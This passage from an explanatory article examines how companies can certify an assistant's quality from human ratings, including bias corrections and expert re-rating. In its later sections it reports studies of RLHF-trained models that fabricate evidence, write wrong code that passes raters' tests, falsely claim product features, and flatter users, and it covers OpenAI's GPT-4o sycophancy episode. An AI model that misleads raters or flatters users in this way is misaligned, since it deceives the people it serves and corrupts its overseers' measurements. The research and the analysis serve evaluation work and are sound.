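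*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by holding out each rater in turn and comparing their ratings with the median of the others. It used ratings of 1,163 code summaries, 400 descriptions of code changes and 124 code samples. On each set as a whole, the best judge from the original study scored lower than the held-out human. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

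On items that people disputed, GPT-4 seemed to beat humans at judging how well a description explained a code change, but a fairer comparison reduced its advantage. On disputed code summaries, a held-out human in the judge's place had the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. An item counts as disputed because those particular raters were far apart, so almost anyone else will look closer to the middle. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require a human-level judge, but the company should measure the judge's correlation with the same kind of label that its certificate uses.

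### What crowd labels still show

Crowd labels are still useful. In the same 683 PRISM pairs, 80% of scores differed by less than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels for many tasks, especially those with clear differences in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks two options correctly if raters consistently prefer the same one, even if they disagree about other options.

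Comparisons between models can remain valid despite a good deal of random error. If raters flip a fraction $r$ of pass/fail marks at random, the measured difference between two models is multiplied by $1-2r$, so it keeps its sign as long as $r$ is below one half. When Wu swapped preference labels at random, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at 16% of labels swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Swapping labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than swapping 30% at random, and real raters are most likely to be unsure about those close pairs.

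An absolute acceptance rate is more sensitive, because random flips change it from $\mu$ to

$$\mu + r(1-2\mu).$$

If raters flip a random 10% of their labels, an assistant with a true reward of 0.90 appears to have 0.82. The certificate is then too cautious, which is the safer direction of error. If raters instead approve a random 10% of answers without reading them, an assistant with a true reward of 0.70 appears to have 0.73, and the certificate is too generous. Both effects belong to $b$, even though each slip is random.

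### Sampling and modelling raters

The plan should name a population of raters, such as customers who have used support in the past year, and draw from it at random. Using many people from a single labelling firm reduces the leniency term, but the result describes only that firm's workforce. The plan should also assign answers to raters at random, because if strict raters get the hard questions, their strictness can't be separated from the questions' difficulty.

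When each rater marks many answers, the analysis has to treat both the items and the raters as random samples. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* therefore resamples both. It used 350 chatbot conversations, all judged by the same 123 raters, to simulate comparisons between a model and a corrupted copy. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave which rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. On social media comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

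The company can also estimate each rater's leniency. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a *Rasch model*, which for pass/fail marks of a single quality reduces to

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \alpha_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that rater $j$ accepts answer $i$, $\theta_i$ is the answer's quality and $\alpha_j$ is the rater's strictness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose correcting labels with models of this family. The company would need some answers that several raters have marked, so that it can compare the raters with one another.

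Such a model shows which raters are stricter than others, but not whether all of them are too lenient, because adding 1 to every $\theta_i$ and every $\alpha_j$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. High agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shared error either. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine language models agreed strongly about whether comments called for violence, even though the models were not using the steps of the response scale in a sensible order.

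### An allowance for shared bias

Since the true reward equals the average intended value plus $b$, a lower bound $L$ on the true reward gives a lower bound of $L - b$ on the average intended value. The company doesn't know $b$, so it subtracts the largest bias it considers plausible. If $L = 0.764$ and that bias is 0.05, the company can claim a lower bound of 0.714. This claim depends on $b$ being no more than 0.05, and the certificate should state that assumption.

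Evidence for $b$ has to come from outside the labels because the same marks can be consistent with different intended values, as with the two companies whose raters gave identical marks. Repeating the ratings doesn't help. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and so passes every consistency check while measuring the wrong thing.

Suppose the company follows up on 200 randomly chosen answers and finds 20 that raters accepted but that didn't solve the customer's problem. To keep the overall chance of error within 5%, it computes two exact bounds, each with a 2.5% chance of error. At most 15.0% of all answers are accepted but don't solve the problem, and the raters' acceptance rate, from 320 out of 400, is at least 75.7%. Subtracting the first bound from the second, the company can claim that at least 60.7% of answers solve the problem. This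 claim ignores rejected answers that did work, which makes it more cautious.

But if 140 of those 200 answers worked, the exact 95% lower bound from the outcomes alone is 0.642, which is higher than the bound with the allowance. So if the company can observe outcomes for a random sample of the fine-tuned model's answers, it should certify the reward directly from those outcomes. It can still use the raters' marks through prediction-powered inference, with the raters as the judge and the outcomes as gold labels.

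An allowance is more useful when the outside evidence is indirect, such as an expert audit of an earlier product, but it may be too small for the new model because training can also increase the raters' error. Complaints are easier to collect but harder to turn into a number. In Zhang and Esposito's study, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the improvement in the adjusted scores. Zhang and Esposito rely only on the direction of the change, because many dissatisfied users never complain and the share who do can change over time.

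## When the model has learned what raters approve

Training can make an earlier allowance for shared bias inaccurate, because a reward model learned from people's choices gives high scores to whatever led people to choose an answer. That includes correctness, but also anything that keeps people from noticing a mistake.

Suppose 60% of the assistant's answers solve the customer's problem, both before and after fine-tuning. Call these the correct answers. Raters approve 90% of them at both times. What changes is how convincing the wrong answers are:

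| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 30% | 50% |
| All answers that raters approve | 66% | 74% |
| Shared bias | +6 points | +14 points |

With 1,000 fresh labels and 740 approvals, the exact lower bound is 0.716. The company can correctly certify that raters approve at least 70% of answers, although no more customers get a working answer than before. A paired comparison with the reference model would show an 8-point gain in approval. Subtracting the 6-point bias that existed before fine-tuning lowers the bound to 0.656, which is still above the real rate of 0.60.

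The raters are as careful as before, but the mix of wrong answers has changed, as it does when a model exploits a judge. Human labels can't correct these errors the way they can correct a judge's, because the labels themselves are wrong.

### Experiments with time-limited raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). On QuALITY, a reading test with passages of a few thousand words, a model chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, both before and after RLHF, without knowing which version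 had produced them.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
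|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The paper's main figures, rises in false approval of 24.1 points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, come from the first and last rows. They cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rises aren't due to a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of outputs, which is worse than chance.

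The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every one of the three to five tests that a student wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. When the team rewarded correctness directly, correctness rose, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

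### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report what they consider major bugs in the code. In the reading experiments, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it had no way to reward correctness. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, cut off at 482 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o rated this excerpt insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. This setup left the model little to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

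They then reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased, whereas it had slipped in the original setup. This is good evidence that the original reading result depends on an unusual setup. But they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the remaining wrong answers could still have become more convincing.

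One of their control runs cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve much, but the decline may have stopped because of the newer model or the new prompts.

The programming experiment had milder problems. Training truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, but its reward depended partly on whether the program worked, so this result seems more reliable than the reading results.

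The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because real raters with limited time can't check a long passage either. It added that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story, and that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices, and that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

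The reply is reasonable as a defence of a deliberately flawed test case, but the paper presented its training as standard practice. Its results still support a narrower claim, that evaluators who had the passage approved more wrong answers from a model trained on a reward that ignored correctness. How often well-built training has this effect is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that products trained on users' feedback have already shown this behaviour. They question how far it happens when the feedback comes from separate annotators, as it more usually does.

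### Shoppers who learned the outcome

Another experiment avoids the missing-passage problem, because the assistant had the facts it needed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A language model played the customer. For one assistant, it gave its feedback at the end of the conversation. For the other, it first learned whether the purchase met its needs. Two hundred people then tried one assistant or the other:

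| | Feedback at the end of the chat | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants would have looked equally good on gold labels collected at the end of the chat. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used simulated training feedback, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other products.

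A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shows what the assistant learned from the first kind of training. When the assistant had information showing that the cheapest product lacked the requested feature, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When that information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The study used fine-tuned models from the earlier experiment, so it explains that result but doesn't independently confirm it.

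### When training increases agreement

*Sycophancy*, in the narrow sense, means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. They start from the ideal solution of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Here $r$ is the learned reward and β measures how hard training pushes. If the reference model agrees with the user's mistake in a share $p$ of its answers, training changes that share by

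$$p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1-m_0}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is its average over correcting answers, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one. At β = 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time goes up to 40%, and one that agreed 1% of the time goes up to only 2.7%. A reference model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, as the paper notes, but only while training is moderate. At β = 5, the same formula takes the second model from 1% to 60%.

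With weak training, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Strong training gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can raise agreement even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

The reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, let $P$ be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, it favours agreement on average if and only if the average of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ over all pairs is above zero. A majority for agreement isn't enough. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average is −0.09, so the reward model favours corrections on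 average.

These results assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. To see whether real reward models have such a gap, Shapira and colleagues wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The model that wrote the replies had been told whether to agree, so 30% to 40% is only a rough guide to how often the gap would occur in training.

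They also derive the smallest change to training that stops agreement from increasing, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. They haven't trained a model this way. The penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

Finally, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. If so, a company that asks customers to rate their own conversations should expect more of this bias than one that uses separate raters.

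### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially judged that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

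Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and no release test measured it. OpenAI went with the users' response over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

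A certificate based on those users' ratings would probably have supported the release as well. If the users were a random sample, the bound on their approval would have been valid, and a larger sample would only have raised it. The experts had noticed something that the ratings did not reflect, but nobody could subtract their impression from a score because it was not a number. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when the measured results look good.

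### Having experts re-rate a random subset

The support company can quantify expert opinion by having experts re-rate a random sample of the answers that ordinary raters have already rated. The sample includes answers the raters rejected, and the experts don't see the original ratings. An expert here is anyone better placed to spot a mistake, such as an engineer with an hour to spare, a rater who can run the suggested fix on a test machine, or someone who calls the customer a week later.

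Let $G$ be the ordinary rater's mark and $V$ the expert's mark. The corrected estimate is the average of $G$ over all the marked answers plus the average of $V-G$ over the answers the expert re-rated. This is prediction-powered inference with the ordinary raters in place of the judge. Medical researchers call this design two-phase or double sampling. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the usual approach when a cheap test makes errors and a perfect one exists.

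Suppose experts re-rate 200 of the 1,000 answers and are always right. A typical result is:

| | Raters approve | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find the answer correct | 108 | 12 |
| Experts find the answer wrong | 40 | 40 |

The average difference is (12 − 40)/200 = −0.14, so the estimate drops from 0.74 to 0.60, which is the true value. Its standard error is 0.035, and the approximate lower bound is 0.543.

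But the experts' marks alone, with 120 correct answers out of 200, have the same standard error. The ordinary marks add no precision, because $V-G$ varies as much as $V$ does. Giving the ordinary marks half weight, as PPI++ would, lowers the standard error to 0.032 and raises the bound to 0.548. The 1,000 ordinary marks then improve the estimate as much as about 38 extra expert marks would. For a guarantee that doesn't rely on the bell curve, the company can apply the exact binomial bound to the experts' marks alone, which gives 0.539.

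At $2 for an ordinary rating and $30 for an expert one, this design costs $8,000. Spending all of it on experts would buy 266 expert ratings and give a standard error of 0.030, which is slightly better. The analysis by Angelopoulos and colleagues also covers this case, since their cheap rater can be anyone and their expensive one can be a human expert. At full weight, ordinary ratings aren't worth buying at any price here, because their mean squared difference from the expert ratings (0.26) exceeds the variance of the expert ratings (0.24). At the best weight, they are worth buying only if an expert rating costs more than about 18 times as much. The threshold was about 8 times before fine-tuning, so training that makes wrong answers more convincing also makes ordinary ratings less worth buying.

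A company that already has the ordinary labels should still use them, with a weight fixed in advance. This correction, like any other, needs expert ratings of the fine-tuned model's own answers.

Experts can be fooled too. If they approve every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, their average approval approaches 0.64 instead of the true 0.60. The corrected certificate then applies to expert approval rather than correctness, so the company should describe how the experts checked the answers.

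### When no one can check better

For some answers, no one available is more accurate than the ordinary raters. One inexpensive option is to have two raters mark the same answer and infer their accuracy from how often they disagree. Bekmetjev and colleagues show that this can work very well if errors are independent. For example, if 10% of people have a disease and a perfect test costs 25 times as much as one that is 95% accurate, repeating the cheaper test gives about half the standard error of the best design that uses the perfect test.

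Raters' errors are not independent when a model has learned what people overlook. If every rater accepts the same wrong answers and rejects the same right ones, the second marks always match the first. The method then estimates that raters make no errors and that 74% of answers are correct. It also requires knowing how the two kinds of error are related. In simulations where the assumed relation was wrong, the estimate was off by up to 12.6 points.

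The company could instead plant answers it knows are wrong and count how many the raters approve. This catches careless raters, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a trained model makes. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automatic detector. It identified faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on programs from their RLHF-trained model.

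What the company can still do is show how much its claim depends on the raters. If raters approve at most a share $f$ of wrong answers, and the certificate gives a lower bound $L$ on approval, then the share of correct answers is at least

$$\frac{L-f}{1-f}.$$

This allows for the worst case, in which raters approve every correct answer. With $L$ = 0.716, it gives:

| Assumed limit on approval of wrong answers | Lower bound on correct answers |
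|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 65% | 0.19 |
| 72% or more | 0 |

A limit of 65% is close to the rate Wen and colleagues measured after training with their task-specific reward model. Their reading task was hard and their setup is disputed, so this limit may be far too pessimistic for support questions. But the company can't rule it out from the labels without a stronger check. If the company has no other basis for choosing $f$, it should certify only that raters approve at least 70% of answers, state how long the raters had and what they could check, and make no claim about how many answers are correct.
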